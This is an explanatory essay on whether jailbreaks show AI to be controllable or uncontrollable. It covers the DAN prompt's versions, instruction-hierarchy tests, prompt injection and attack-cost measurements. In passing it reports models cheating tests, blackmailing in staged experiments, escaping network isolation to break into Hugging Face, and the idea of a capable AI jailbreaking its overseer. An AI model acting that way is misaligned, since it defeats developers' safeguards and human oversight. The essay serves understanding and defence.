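# Do jailbreaks show that AI is too controllable? The argument and its critics

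## What a jailbreak is, and what control and alignment mean

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to do something its developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trained or instructed it to refuse. The input is usually ordinary text typed by someone using the finished product. The term comes from mobile phones, which owners "jailbreak" to get round the manufacturer's restrictions. Users began jailbreaking chatbots soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and they still do.

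Researchers disagree about what this shows. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, counts jailbreaks among the early signs that the technology is very difficult to control. Its 2026 memo *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* states that a few words are enough to make any model to date behave in ways radically unlike what its developer intended. Others reply that a jailbroken model is doing exactly what a person told it to do, which looks more like obedience than a loss of control. The dispute is partly about facts and partly about the word "control", and separating the two takes a little knowledge of how a company makes a chatbot.

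### How a developer makes a chatbot

A chatbot starts out as a program that continues text. In pretraining, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026), the developer feeds a neural network billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. Whenever the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights, which are the strengths of the network's internal connections. The result is a "base model" that has learned grammar, chemistry, programming, courtesy and abuse from the same text, and will continue almost any passage in almost any voice.

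To narrow this down, OpenAI trains its models further on text laid out as conversations, in which the model plays only one participant, the assistant. This character is the model's default persona, and it is what most people mean by ChatGPT or Claude. To shape how the assistant behaves, developers have people judge the model's answers, then train it by rewarding the kind they like and penalising the kind they don't. People can't judge enough answers by hand, so the developer usually trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their judgements and score answers in their place. *Capability Control Should Be a Separate Goal From Alignment*, a position paper by Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), points out that the reward model has learned from particular kinds of behaviour and may misjudge what people would prefer in situations that nobody rated.

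Refusal training uses the same methods for a narrower purpose. The developer collects requests it does not want the model to fulfil, pairs them with refusals, and trains the model to respond that way. No developer can list every harmful request, so refusal training relies on the model generalising from the ones on the list. Sometimes the model generalises too far and refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and sometimes it does not generalise far enough and answers harmful ones. A model can also give the right answers in training for reasons its developer did not intend, as OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges, and then behave differently in new situations.

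Refusal training mostly leaves a model's underlying abilities in place. Siddiqui and colleagues cite evidence that training on demonstrations or preferences suppresses abilities without removing them. A model that has learned to decline a chemistry question, for example, still has the knowledge to answer it. If training removed that knowledge, a jailbreak would have very little to unlock.

After training, the developer can still steer the model with standing instructions, which it places before the conversation and which users often never see. A business that builds a product on the model can add its own instructions. (OpenAI calls such a business a "developer", but most writing on AI safety uses that word for the company that trains the model.) The user's message comes last. All of this reaches the model as text, so the developer also has to train the model to give some of the text more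 weight than the rest.

OpenAI publishes its ranking in the Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) the order runs as follows:

- "root" rules, which nobody can override in a conversation
- OpenAI's own system-level instructions
- instructions from the business that built the application
- the user's requests
- soft guidelines, which context alone can override

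Web pages, quoted documents and the output of other programs have no authority unless someone higher in the chain of command grants it. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent, and announced the change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged.

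### Where a jailbreak comes in

Suppose a company wants a chatbot that never insults anyone. It puts the rule in the model's standing instructions and trains the model on a few thousand requests for insults, each paired with a polite refusal. A user asks for a cutting verse about a colleague, and the model declines. The user rewords the request and the model declines again, but after a third wording it writes the verse.

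The third message is a jailbreak. The model could write insults all along because it learned how in pretraining. The company's training covered most of the ways people ask for them, but the user found one it did not cover, and did so without altering the weights or breaking into a server.

The same four insulting lines about a haircut can be a jailbreak on one company's chatbot and allowed on another's, depending on whether the company lets users ask for them. OpenAI also has a policy against abusive output, but treats it as a default that users may set aside, so the model should generally roast someone who asks for it. Users can't set aside the rule against helping to make a bomb, which the model should follow whatever they write.

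A jailbreak differs from two similar failures. If the model insulted Martin without being asked, that would be a malfunction. If it insulted him because of a hidden instruction in a web page it was reading, that would be a prompt injection, in which the instruction comes from someone other than the developer or the user. Bengio and colleagues define jailbreaking more narrowly, as the use of prompts that people design to bypass safeguards and obtain harmful content. The broader definition is useful because it covers the example of Martin's haircut, where little is at stake and the mechanism is easier to see.

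### Four questions inside one word

Whether the chatbot was out of control when it wrote the verse depends on what "control" means. Bengio and colleagues define it as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, including by adjusting or halting the system. This definition is sensible, but it doesn't specify whose desires count. People who argue about jailbreaks tend to assume different answers without saying so, and they use the word "control" for at least four different questions.

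1. **Can anyone steer the model?** Yes. The user did it with three short messages.

2. **Can its developer steer it?** Only in part. The company wanted no insults and got fewer insults. This is the question behind MIRI's memo, which includes an example with no jailbreak in it. Elon Musk's company xAI set out to build a "truth-seeking" chatbot, Grok, which in 2025 began calling itself "MechaHitler" and posting antisemitic remarks. Musk described changing the standing instructions without success and blamed something deeper in the model. By Musk's own account Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated". Users could push it around easily, and its maker could not get it to behave as planned.

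3. **Does its behaviour hold under pressure?** The refusal survived two attempts and failed at the third. Robustness is the usual term for this: how far a trained behaviour holds up under unfamiliar or hostile inputs.

4. **Does it have aims of its own?** Nothing in the story suggests so. The model wrote an insult because someone asked for one. Fears of AI systems seizing power mostly concern this question, and MIRI keeps its evidence on it (models that cheated on tests, or resorted to blackmail in staged experiments) under separate headings from jailbreaks.

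The answer to one of these questions reveals little about the others. A model with no aims, which simply followed the latest instruction, would be very easy to jailbreak. One pursuing its own goal might be very hard to jailbreak, because a user's coaxing would interfere with that goal. Better resistance to jailbreaks is worth having, but it would not show that a model was safe on the fourth count.

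Siddiqui and colleagues think developers don't clearly separate the second and third questions. They say alignment depends on context, because an answer that suits a classroom may be unethical or illegal somewhere else. Attackers exploit that dependence by supplying a false context. For the most dangerous abilities, they want developers to pursue a separate goal, "capability control". This means setting fixed limits that hold in every context and against deliberate attack, and enforcing them in the training data, the weights and the software around the model. They concede that current methods fall short.

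### Misuse, misalignment, and "aligned with whom?"

Misuse is harm that a person intends and uses the model to cause. Misalignment is a model acting on aims or dispositions that its trainers did not intend. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) handles the two separately. Against misuse, the company tests whether a model can cause serious harm and, if so, tightens security and restricts deployment. Its work on misalignment begins with good oversight. Anyone who treats jailbreaks only as misuse will tend to look for the first kind of remedy and may see no reason to look for the second.

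Jailbreaks are hard to classify as either misuse or misalignment, though. If a fraudster gets a chatbot to write a scam letter it should have refused to write, that is misuse, because the fraudster intends the harm. But the model's readiness to comply is also a disposition that the developer tried to train out of it. OpenAI has had trouble with similar boundaries. Its 2025 Model Spec listed three kinds of risk: misaligned goals, errors of execution, and harmful instructions. It counted a model misled by hidden text on a website as a case of misaligned goals. According to Mowshowitz, the October 2026 version puts manipulation by third parties in its own category, separate from failures that originate with the model and harmful instructions from users or application builders.

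Reducing one of these risks can also increase the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a highly capable system that reliably serves human goals is also a powerful tool for people with terrible goals. They think some approaches to alignment could in principle avoid this trade-off, but they also call for robustness, technical controls and especially good governance.

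The word "aligned" is ambiguous because it can refer to different people's intentions, values or norms. Bengio and colleagues define alignment as a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, and add that the humans may be developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats alignment as a relation among four parties: the AI system, its user, its developer and society. On this view, a system is misaligned when it favours one party at another's expense, for instance by manipulating users to serve the developer's goals. The verse about Martin was what the user wanted but not what the company wanted, and Martin, who belongs to "society" here, had no say.

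Always siding with the developer would be a mistaken way to resolve the ambiguity. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) cites work by Gabriel and Keeling on systems that advance their developer's interests at the expense of users, a failure that standard discussions of alignment have tended to leave out. The paper itself proposes that developers owe users duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour, of the kind the law imposes on people in positions of trust. A chatbot that no user could jailbreak would be firmly under its developer's control, which could be good or bad depending on the developer.

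### The controllability argument and three tests for it

*AI is easy to control*, a 2023 essay by Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, argues that jailbreaks are a way for people to control AI, because a jailbreak works by the model following a person's input. On this view, called the controllability argument here, jailbreaks are a problem of misuse and not, as they are usually read, evidence that AI is uncontrollable.

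In a comment on Byrnes (2023), *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, the researcher Sam Marks objected that the developer had wanted a model that would never produce certain content, whatever the input, so a successful attack means the developer failed to align the model. Another objection is that if rewording a request can undo a refusal, the refusal may never have reflected the value the developer meant to teach. If so, the model could also go wrong without an attacker.

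Definitions alone will not decide between these positions, but cases can help if we ask the same questions about each. Who controlled the model, meaning whose instructions determined what it did? Did that person get what they wanted? Did the values the developer trained into the model hold? In the case of the verse about Martin, the user controlled the model and got what they wanted, and the trained values did not hold. Pope and Belrose can point to the first two answers. Their critics can point to the third, and to the fact that the person in control was not the developer. The controllability argument covers only behaviour that some person was steering, so it would not apply to a case in which a model did something nobody had asked for.

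## Users against OpenAI over ChatGPT, 2022 to 2023: the argument that jailbreaks are control

Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, the blogger Scott Alexander cited jailbreaks as evidence that the world's leading AI companies could not control their AIs. OpenAI had tried hard to stop the chatbot from producing offensive text or helping with crimes, but in December 2022 users were getting it to do both. Pope and Belrose later tried to rebut this kind of interpretation.

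Alexander objected to OpenAI's reliance on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had already tried something similar on a smaller scale when it trained a story-writing model to avoid violent scenes. By Alexander's account, Redwood had to find and penalise about six thousand bad responses to halve their rate, and clever prompting could still get violence out of the model. If each further six thousand halved the rate again, sixty thousand would reduce it to about a thousandth of its starting level. That would be a big improvement, but with millions of users it would still leave many failures.

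Alexander expected OpenAI to get past its immediate embarrassment. Its models might become about as secure as ordinary software, which intelligence agencies and a few obsessives can break while everyone else uses it as intended. The danger would be an AI for which a single failure was a disaster, or one clever enough to behave well under observation and badly afterwards. ChatGPT misbehaved where OpenAI could see it, collect the failures and train against them. Alexander argued that OpenAI had applied its best methods to a goal it cared about and had failed, not that ChatGPT had plans of its own.

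People who fear extinction from AI may not rely on this argument. Mikhail Samin, who shares that fear, replied to Pope and Belrose in *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*. Samin accepted that some people cite jailbreaks this way but added that "this is not an argument of the x-risk community" ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Samin expects developers to have little trouble shaping systems below a certain level of ability, and worries about the ones above it. On that view, the behaviour of a 2022 chatbot, good or bad, is weak evidence about the more capable ones.

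Samin's remark does not fit everyone in that community today. In its 2026 memo, MIRI cites jailbreaks as support for the claim that a model's friendly persona is no guide to what lies underneath, and says people often find them within hours of a new model's release. But jailbreaks are one of more than a dozen items in the memo, and most of the others don't involve them, so MIRI could leave out jailbreaks and keep its conclusion.

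### Eleven versions of DAN

The best-known jailbreak of the period began as an experiment by a college student, who gave only the name Walker. He asked ChatGPT to play a character called DAN, for "Do Anything Now", who was not bound by the usual rules. According to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT’s evil twin, DAN* (2023), users got DAN to say that the CIA had killed President Kennedy and that DAN longed to become a real person. DAN also gave 21 December 2045, at 11:11 a.m., as the date of the "singularity", the point at which AI becomes too smart for people to control.

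Walker posted the prompt on Reddit in December 2022, and within days some users found that it no longer worked. ChatGPT refused certain questions, including some about covid-19, even while playing DAN. Users changed the wording until it worked again and numbered the results DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. By February, asking the model to pretend was no longer enough, and the fifth version added a made-up penalty for dropping the character. Vice dated that version to 4 February 2023, and a sixth version and a shorter variant called SAM ("Simple DAN") to 7 February. By September, when Pope wrote about the contest, DAN had reached version 11.

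OpenAI's side of the contest is harder to reconstruct. The company declined to discuss DAN with The Washington Post and seldom explained how it dealt with particular loopholes. Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, had told the newspaper in December that OpenAI was updating ChatGPT's model every week. Users mostly inferred the rest from what stopped working. Not every update made the model harder to break. *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, described a later version as much easier to break than the one OpenAI had patched on 15 December, though the benchmark to support this was not yet available. The post rated the problem among the most severe it covered but predicted, without high confidence, that better engineering and more capable systems would make it disappear.

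The contest between users and OpenAI continued in the spring of 2023. Alex Albert, a computer science student, ran a website where visitors submitted jailbreaks and voted on how well they worked. Metz (2023) reported in *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts* that one of the site's older prompts worked only occasionally on GPT-4, the model OpenAI had just released. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, expected "sort of a race" in which some jailbreaks would stop working and users would find new ones. OpenAI could also warn, suspend or ban users who kept trying jailbreaks.

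But it did not treat all of them as opponents. Its president, Greg Brockman, shared one of Albert's posts and said that OpenAI was considering paying people to find weak spots. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, went further in a March 2023 interview. According to the notes in *Sam Altman on GPT-4, ChatGPT, and the Future of AI*, Altman said that OpenAI wanted users to have a lot of control within broad bounds, and that jailbreaking showed it had not yet worked out how to give it to them. The more progress it made, the less anyone would need to jailbreak. Some of what people were unlocking fits this description. Albert used jailbreaks to get better imitations of Ernest Hemingway, and Riedl used one to make ChatGPT predict the winner of a college basketball tournament. (It picked Gonzaga, which lost.)

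### The argument

Pope was already a prominent critic of the case for AI doom. In September 2023, as Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* relates, Pope won the $50,000 first prize in an essay contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. The winning essay attacked the idea of a "sharp left turn", a sudden shift in which an AI gains general abilities and departs from human values. That same month Pope took up jailbreaks, while arguing that AI would be so easy to control that it might concentrate power. The reasoning comes down to three steps:

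1. Writing a prompt is a way of controlling a model, just as training it is.
2. When a developer's technique and a user's technique pull in different directions, the model typically behaves according to whichever came last.
3. So somebody is controlling the model throughout, though it is different people at different times.

Pope concludes that jailbreaks are not evidence that current AI systems are uncontrollable. A critic who rejects this conclusion would have to say that prompting is not real control. Pope thinks that would be odd, because prompting in a broad sense (offers, threats, arguments, appeals to feeling) is arguably the main way people control one another, and it works far better on AIs.

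Pope compares the contest between OpenAI and its users to ping-pong. A spectator who concluded that the ball had a built-in tendency to reverse direction shortly after being hit would be overlooking the players. Someone who sees a chatbot alternate between refusing and complying, and concludes that AI is inherently hard to control, makes the same mistake by overlooking OpenAI and its users.

Pope and Belrose wrote in *AI is easy to control*, published on 28 November 2023, that "jailbreaks are themselves an AI control method", a line Sam Marks quotes in a comment on Byrnes. Another commenter there defended the claim on the grounds that a person, not the AI, has to carry out the jailbreak. Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) have since formulated a similar idea mathematically in *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*, treating a jailbreak as a way of aligning a model, while it is in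 use, with an objective other than its developer's.

According to Byrnes's summary of their essay, Pope and Belrose put the risk of human extinction from future AI at about 1%. Showing that jailbreaks are not evidence of uncontrollability would remove one objection to that estimate, but the estimate would still need other support.

### Is prompting a form of control?

The first premise is hard to deny outright, because a developer's standing instructions are prompts too. If a paragraph from OpenAI at the top of a conversation counts as control, a paragraph from Walker further down should too.

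The two kinds of control differ in reach, though. Walker's prompt affected one conversation at a time, and anyone else who wanted DAN had to paste it in again. Even a user who succeeded completely had no say over what the model did for other people. OpenAI was trying to set a rule for everybody, and its training affected every conversation with the model.

Accepting the premise also creates a problem for the optimists. Pope ranks training among the most powerful means of controlling an AI, because the developer chooses the data, sets the reward for each action and can test the result in millions of situations. Belrose, also commenting on Byrnes, based the general case on "white-box" optimisation, which adjusts a network's weights directly, and treated prompting as a fallback that would still leave people better placed with AI than they are with other humans. In a jailbreak, a user's prompt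 overrides the developer's training. OpenAI controlled the weights, the data and the reward, yet a student could get around its training by typing into a text box. If training gives developers as much control as Pope and Belrose think, this should have been difficult.

Some of the advantages Pope lists are also available to attackers. Pope observes that people can try one prompt after another on an AI without its knowing, and can lie to it or threaten it without repercussions. That helps a developer running experiments, but also a user attempting a jailbreak. After ten failed attempts, the user can open a new conversation in which the model has no record of them, whereas a human employee who had turned down the same stranger ten times would be getting suspicious. The user's account may still have a record of the attempts, which is why bans matter.

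By Pope's broad standard, a con artist who talks a bank clerk into handing over money has controlled the clerk. That is a fair use of the word, and the clerk was not plotting against the bank. But if the bank learned that its clerks would do this for anyone with a good enough story, it would not conclude that it had its staff under control.

### Does the last instruction win?

Taken literally, the second premise is false. Training finishes before a user types anything, so the user's technique always comes last. If the latest technique always prevailed, no chatbot would refuse a request, and users would not have needed eleven versions of DAN.

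Pope says only that this is the "typical" result, and what is typical depends on which attempts one counts. People share the prompts that work, and the word "jailbreak" itself covers only the attempts that succeed. If one rewording in a hundred succeeds and its inventor posts only that one, forum readers see a model that complies every time. Albert's website strengthened this effect by letting visitors vote weaker prompts down.

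The premise is more accurate as a description of rounds. OpenAI changes the model and the old prompts fail, then users find a new wording that works until the next change. In early 2023, whoever had moved most recently often had the advantage. There were exceptions, such as OpenAI's update after 15 December, which apparently helped users by leaving the model weaker against jailbreaks, even though OpenAI had moved last.

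Later evidence fits the premise less well. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it has found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, in every system it has tested. It also compared two models released six months apart and found that experts needed 40 times as long to find jailbreaks for biological misuse in one as in the other. The experts acted last throughout that search, but acting last gained them nothing until they found a jailbreak that worked.

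In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to find out how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while attackers broke those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. The attackers moved last against all four models, so moving last is a poor predictor of who wins. The tests covered all of a model's protections, which can include filters around it, so the results don't show how much of the difference comes from training.

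A more accurate premise would be that the model follows whichever technique is more effective on a given input. This is probably true, but it is nearly a definition of "effective", and it leaves open how often the developers' technique will be the more effective one, which is the question they care about.

### Is somebody always in control?

The third step has the same problem and a second one. Pope describes control as passing back and forth between developers and users, as if one of them held all of it at any moment, but in the DAN conversations both had some control at once. When ChatGPT kept playing DAN but refused to discuss covid-19, Walker's prompt was determining its manner and OpenAI's training was determining which questions it would answer, so neither side had quite what it wanted.

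Walker's control over DAN was also rather coarse. The prompt removed a set of refusals and specified a character who ignored rules, but not one who blamed the CIA or yearned to be human. Those details came from the model, presumably because its pretraining text describes many rebellious machines. Walker described the aim as getting ChatGPT to "Be your real self", which leaves almost everything open. Walker got the model to stop refusing, but a user who asks for a working computer program and gets one has much more control over what the model produces.

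So "somebody is always in control" overstates what the contest showed. In most of the reported exchanges, somebody had influenced the model in a direction they liked, which is enough to distinguish a jailbroken chatbot from a machine acting on its own initiative. But the model may still have gone on to do things that nobody had chosen.

The ping-pong comparison has a similar limit. The players cause the ball's changes of direction, but they can send it back and forth so easily only because it is light and bouncy. They could not do the same with a cannonball. Being easy for anyone to redirect is therefore a property of the ball. ChatGPT had the same property, and OpenAI was trying to train it out.

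### What would count against it?

Elsewhere in the same piece, Pope argues that AIs are becoming more controllable and more robust as they grow, and that each OpenAI assistant up to GPT-4 was more robustly aligned than the one before. Together with the passage on jailbreaks, this seems to make his argument impossible to disprove, since a successful jailbreak counts as control by the user and a failed one counts as control by the developer.

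A little probability shows why both halves cannot stand as they are. Let C be the claim that AI is controllable, and let R be the observation that a model resists a jailbreak. Then

P(C) = P(C | R) × P(R) + P(C | not R) × P(not R)

Here P(C | R) is the probability of C after seeing the model resist, and P(C | not R) is the probability after seeing it give way. P(C), the probability before seeing either result, is a weighted average of the two. If resistance raises confidence in C, then giving way must lower it, provided both results were possible. So Pope cannot, using the same C, count robustness as evidence for controllability and also hold that jailbreaks are no evidence either way.

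Noticing that C has changed meaning resolves the problem. In the passage on jailbreaks, "controllable" means that somebody can steer the model. Robustness, if anything, counts slightly against that claim, because fewer people can steer a model that resists users. In the passage on robustness, "controllable" means that the developer can steer the model, which is what Alexander meant all along. Robustness supports this second claim, and every successful jailbreak is slight evidence against it.

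Pope could accept this and rely on the trend instead. Jailbreaks would then be evidence that developers had weak control in 2023, though that control strengthened as models improved. This position is reasonable and fairly close to Alexander's own forecast that chatbots would end up about as secure as ordinary software. AISI's findings are consistent with both views, since experts can still jailbreak every model tested, but some models take them far longer. The two sides still disagree about whether that level of security is good enough for an AI that could do enormous damage in one failure. Alexander thought it was not, and a decline in successful jailbreaks cannot settle that question.

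A better reply keeps to the first meaning, in which an uncontrollable model is one that nobody can steer, and jailbreaks are the wrong place to look for that. The argument would then fail if a model carried on with some project whatever its users typed and however its developer retrained it, or if it behaved well in tests and pursued something else afterwards. Pope considered the second possibility. He told a critic that Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot built on GPT-4, had misbehaved so openly that models of that level evidently did not hide their bad behaviour for strategic reasons. Evidence of strategic hiding would therefore have counted against his view.

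In July 2026, OpenAI's models got round controls meant to isolate them from the internet during internal cybersecurity tests, according to the company's technical report (OpenAI, 2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the models also broke into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models, and that OpenAI did not learn of it until a week later. Unlike DAN, an incident like this could be evidence that nobody was controlling the AI.

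The reply makes the argument testable by setting a low bar for what counts as a controllable AI, but Pope and Belrose need a higher one for their larger case. They expect control to last because each generation of controllable AIs can help people control the next. In practice, one model would read a more capable model's output and decide whether it is safe. The more capable model would be supplying the overseer's input, as Walker did with ChatGPT, and could try to jailbreak it. An overseer that follows whoever addressed it last would be useless. Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on Byrnes, accepted that the chain would work if each generation could ensure a fairly strong form of alignment in the next, but doubted that weaker forms would be enough. A commenter on *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* listed jailbreaking among the obvious ways a superhuman AI's plans could get past a language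 model vetting them.

### What the argument establishes

Even if the critics are right on all these points and every jailbreak is a failure by the developer, Pope's argument still means that a jailbroken model's statements about itself need to be read alongside the request that produced them. When DAN said that it wanted to become a real person, that was poor evidence that ChatGPT had a hidden wish, because Walker had just asked for a character who had broken free of its rules. Luis Ceze, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, made a similar point to The Washington Post about the invented penalty in DAN's fifth version. The model was producing likely next words, and the likely response to a threat is to act afraid and comply.

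The argument also ties jailbreaks to Pope's larger worry, the concentration of power, because better refusals move control from users to the developer.

Even Marks, who counted a successful jailbreak as the developer's failure to align the model, agreed that the attacker had succeeded in aligning it. In 2023, then, an outsider with no access to the weights could sometimes get a leading model to serve their own purposes with a few paragraphs of English. Pope could fairly call that control, and OpenAI had spent months trying to prevent it.

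## When developer, user and web page give conflicting orders: whose control is it?

Sam Marks argued, against Pope and Belrose, that a successful jailbreak means the developer failed at alignment. Marks gave the example of a model that said racist things under a little hostile pressure, though its developer wanted it never to say them. Marks traced part of the failure to pretraining, which leaves a model inclined to continue text the way a plausible web page would. On this view, removing such tendencies is part of alignment, so a jailbreak that exploits them shows that the developer hasn't finished aligning the model.

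Marks's point does not depend on chatbots being dangerous. In the same comment, Marks was very optimistic about staying safe with language models not much smarter than the smartest humans, and worried mainly about systems far smarter than that.

Noosphere89, the commenter who replied that a human has to carry out the jailbreak, concluded that "humans can still retain control of the model".

This reply is right that a chatbot has shown no sign of wanting to recite slurs if it does so only because someone worked for an hour to get them. But its conclusion generalizes from "a human" to "humans". People want different things from a model, and the person who succeeded here was the one the developer was trying to stop.

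Marks's verdict also leaves out how serious the failure is. A developer that wants a model never to do something has failed by its own standard if the model does it even very rarely. That failure could be trivial or disastrous, depending on what the model does, how rarely it does it, and how hard people have to work to make it.

### Control as a relation

It helps to specify who has control, over which model and which behaviour, and against how much opposing effort. In early 2023, OpenAI had fair control over whether ChatGPT answered forbidden questions when users simply asked them, but much less against people who were rewriting the DAN jailbreak prompt.

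Suppose the developer forbids an answer that a user wants. Let p(E) be the probability that a user who puts in effort E gets that answer. The developer's control over the answer at that level of effort is then 1 − p(E).

In these terms, Pope was looking at p and Marks at 1 − p, so they can agree about what happened and still disagree about which number deserves attention.

Effort can be measured in time, money or attempts. The UK's AI Security Institute measured it by timing its experts, and FAR.AI measured it by pricing attacks. A claim that a company "controls its model" is hard to test without an estimate of the effort needed to break that control.

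### One success in 3,000 attempts

The developer has to win every round of this contest, while the user has to win only one. Suppose a refusal fails once in 1,000 attempts and each attempt is independent of the others. The probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.999^n

A developer can lose control to a persistent user even if the model refuses 99.9% of the time. The user's chance of succeeding at least once passes one half at the 693rd attempt and reaches about 95% (1 − 0.999^3000) after 3,000 attempts.

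| Failures per attempt | Chance of a success in 100 attempts | Chance of a success in 3,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 26% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 3% |

To limit the same user to a 5% chance of success, the developer would need a failure rate of about 1 in 58,000. Whether that is worth the effort depends on the behaviour. A company can tolerate one success in 3,000 if the forbidden output is a rude verse, but if it is help with a weapon, one success may be all the user needs.

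Real attempts are not independent. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 might mean that every wording has the same small chance of working, as the formula assumes. But it might also mean that one wording in 1,000 always works and the other 999 never do. In that case, success depends on how many different wordings a user tries. A user who picks one at random and sends it 3,000 times has a 0.1% chance of success, while a user who tries all 1,000 is certain to succeed.

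Attackers also learn from near misses, so their later attempts may be better. Once somebody publishes a working jailbreak, the next person may need only one attempt. But the developer can ban an account long before the 3,000th attempt.

The evidence suggests that determined attackers usually succeed. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, cite work by Nasr and colleagues in which human attackers routinely reached success rates at or near 100% against models with near-perfect scores on safety benchmarks. They attribute this gap to the benchmarks measuring whether a model recognises known attacks, whereas real attackers adapt until something works.

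### How developers rank instructions

Developers try to settle these conflicts in advance by ranking the sources of instructions. OpenAI's chain of command, with its own rules at the top and web pages at the bottom, is the best-documented attempt. In the April 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) described its purpose as maximising "steerability and control for users and developers" within clear boundaries. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that when instructions conflict, the model should follow both the letter and the spirit of the one with higher authority.

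According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 version, explicit instructions override implicit ones at the same level, and after that later ones override earlier ones. So Pope's premise that the latest technique wins is close to official policy for two instructions of equal rank. The ranking is meant to prevent a user from overriding OpenAI's instructions just by giving later ones.

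The October 2026 revision kept the ranking and said more about how to apply it. Mowshowitz picks out some additions that bear on control:

- The model should actively support human attempts to oversee, correct or shut it down.
- It should not get round a prohibition by delegating the forbidden task.
- It may point out something the user might regret, but should not treat its own prediction of what the user would eventually decide as the user's decision.

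That last rule protects users from a model that overrules them for their own good. OpenAI applies the same approach to instructions from businesses and from itself.

Anthropic publishes a constitution for its model, Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the October revision may have widened the gap. Either kind of document can set out whose instructions should prevail, but how much opposing effort a model will withstand has to be measured. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade report, quotes OpenAI as saying that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

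### Do models obey the ranking?

In 2024 Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to follow such a ranking. The system message, which holds the standing instructions, would come first, then the user's messages, then the output of tools, such as a web page or file the model retrieves. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) point out in *IH-Benchmark* that jailbreaks and prompt injections can both be analysed as failures of this ranking, since in both cases lower-ranked text gets the model to break a higher-ranked instruction.

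The early results were poor. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave six models from 2024 pairs of instructions that could not both be followed. The system message might ask for at least ten sentences while the user asked for a blog post about a trip to Japan in fewer than five. The test combined 100 tasks with six kinds of conflict and ran each combination twice, swapping which instruction was in the system message. Software checked the 1,200 cases. Given one instruction alone, the models followed it 75% to 91% of the time. Given both, they followed the system message's instruction and not the user's in 10% to 46% of cases, depending on the model. Telling the model that it must always obey the system message helped, but the best result on the simple prompts was 64%, from GPT-4o.

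The opposing effort in this experiment was one sentence from a user who wanted a short blog post, so E was about as small as it could be. Marks's point about hostile pressure therefore understates the problem for models of that generation, because a user who wasn't attacking anything could override the developer's instructions on sentence length.

The models' default tendencies decided some of the conflicts. When neither instruction had priority, all six favoured lowercase over capitals and more than ten sentences over fewer than five. A user who asked for lowercase and got it may therefore have had less influence than it seemed.

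Geng and colleagues also counted replies that satisfied neither instruction. When the system message simply stated its instruction, GPT-4o mentioned the conflict in 12% of its replies. In those replies it followed the system message 47.9% of the time, the user 0.7%, and neither 51.4%. The simple sum of p and 1 − p leaves out this third result. Some of the replies that followed neither may have been attempts at compromise, because an answer in both languages, for example, counted as satisfying neither instruction. When a model compromises between the developer and the user, it is hard to say which of them was in control.

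Later models do considerably better on average. McCauley and colleagues at the security company HiddenLayer built 2,688 test scenarios and ran 32 model configurations through them five times each. The scenarios covered wording, format, forbidden topics, confidential data and permission to use tools. On average, the models upheld the system message against the user in 84.6% of cases, and the user's instructions against text from a tool in 69.6%. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%.

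These figures are not directly comparable with those of Geng and colleagues because the tests differ, but the highest score suggests that a developer can make a ranking hold fairly well. Even at that score, the ranking failed about once in 45 cases. Each test also involved only one user request, so the results provide little evidence about users who keep trying. A good score against users did not guarantee a good score against tools, which matters for assistants that spend much of their time reading other people's text.

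Several teams have looked for ways to improve the ranking. *IH-Challenge* (2026) describes training data in which a small program checks whether the model obeyed the higher-ranked instruction. The program works whatever the lower-ranked messages contain, so researchers can make them as hostile as they like. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, tested models with more levels of priority, which an agent with many sources of instructions might need. Every model's accuracy fell as the number of levels rose from six to twelve, and the researchers doubt that more reasoning effort alone will fix this.

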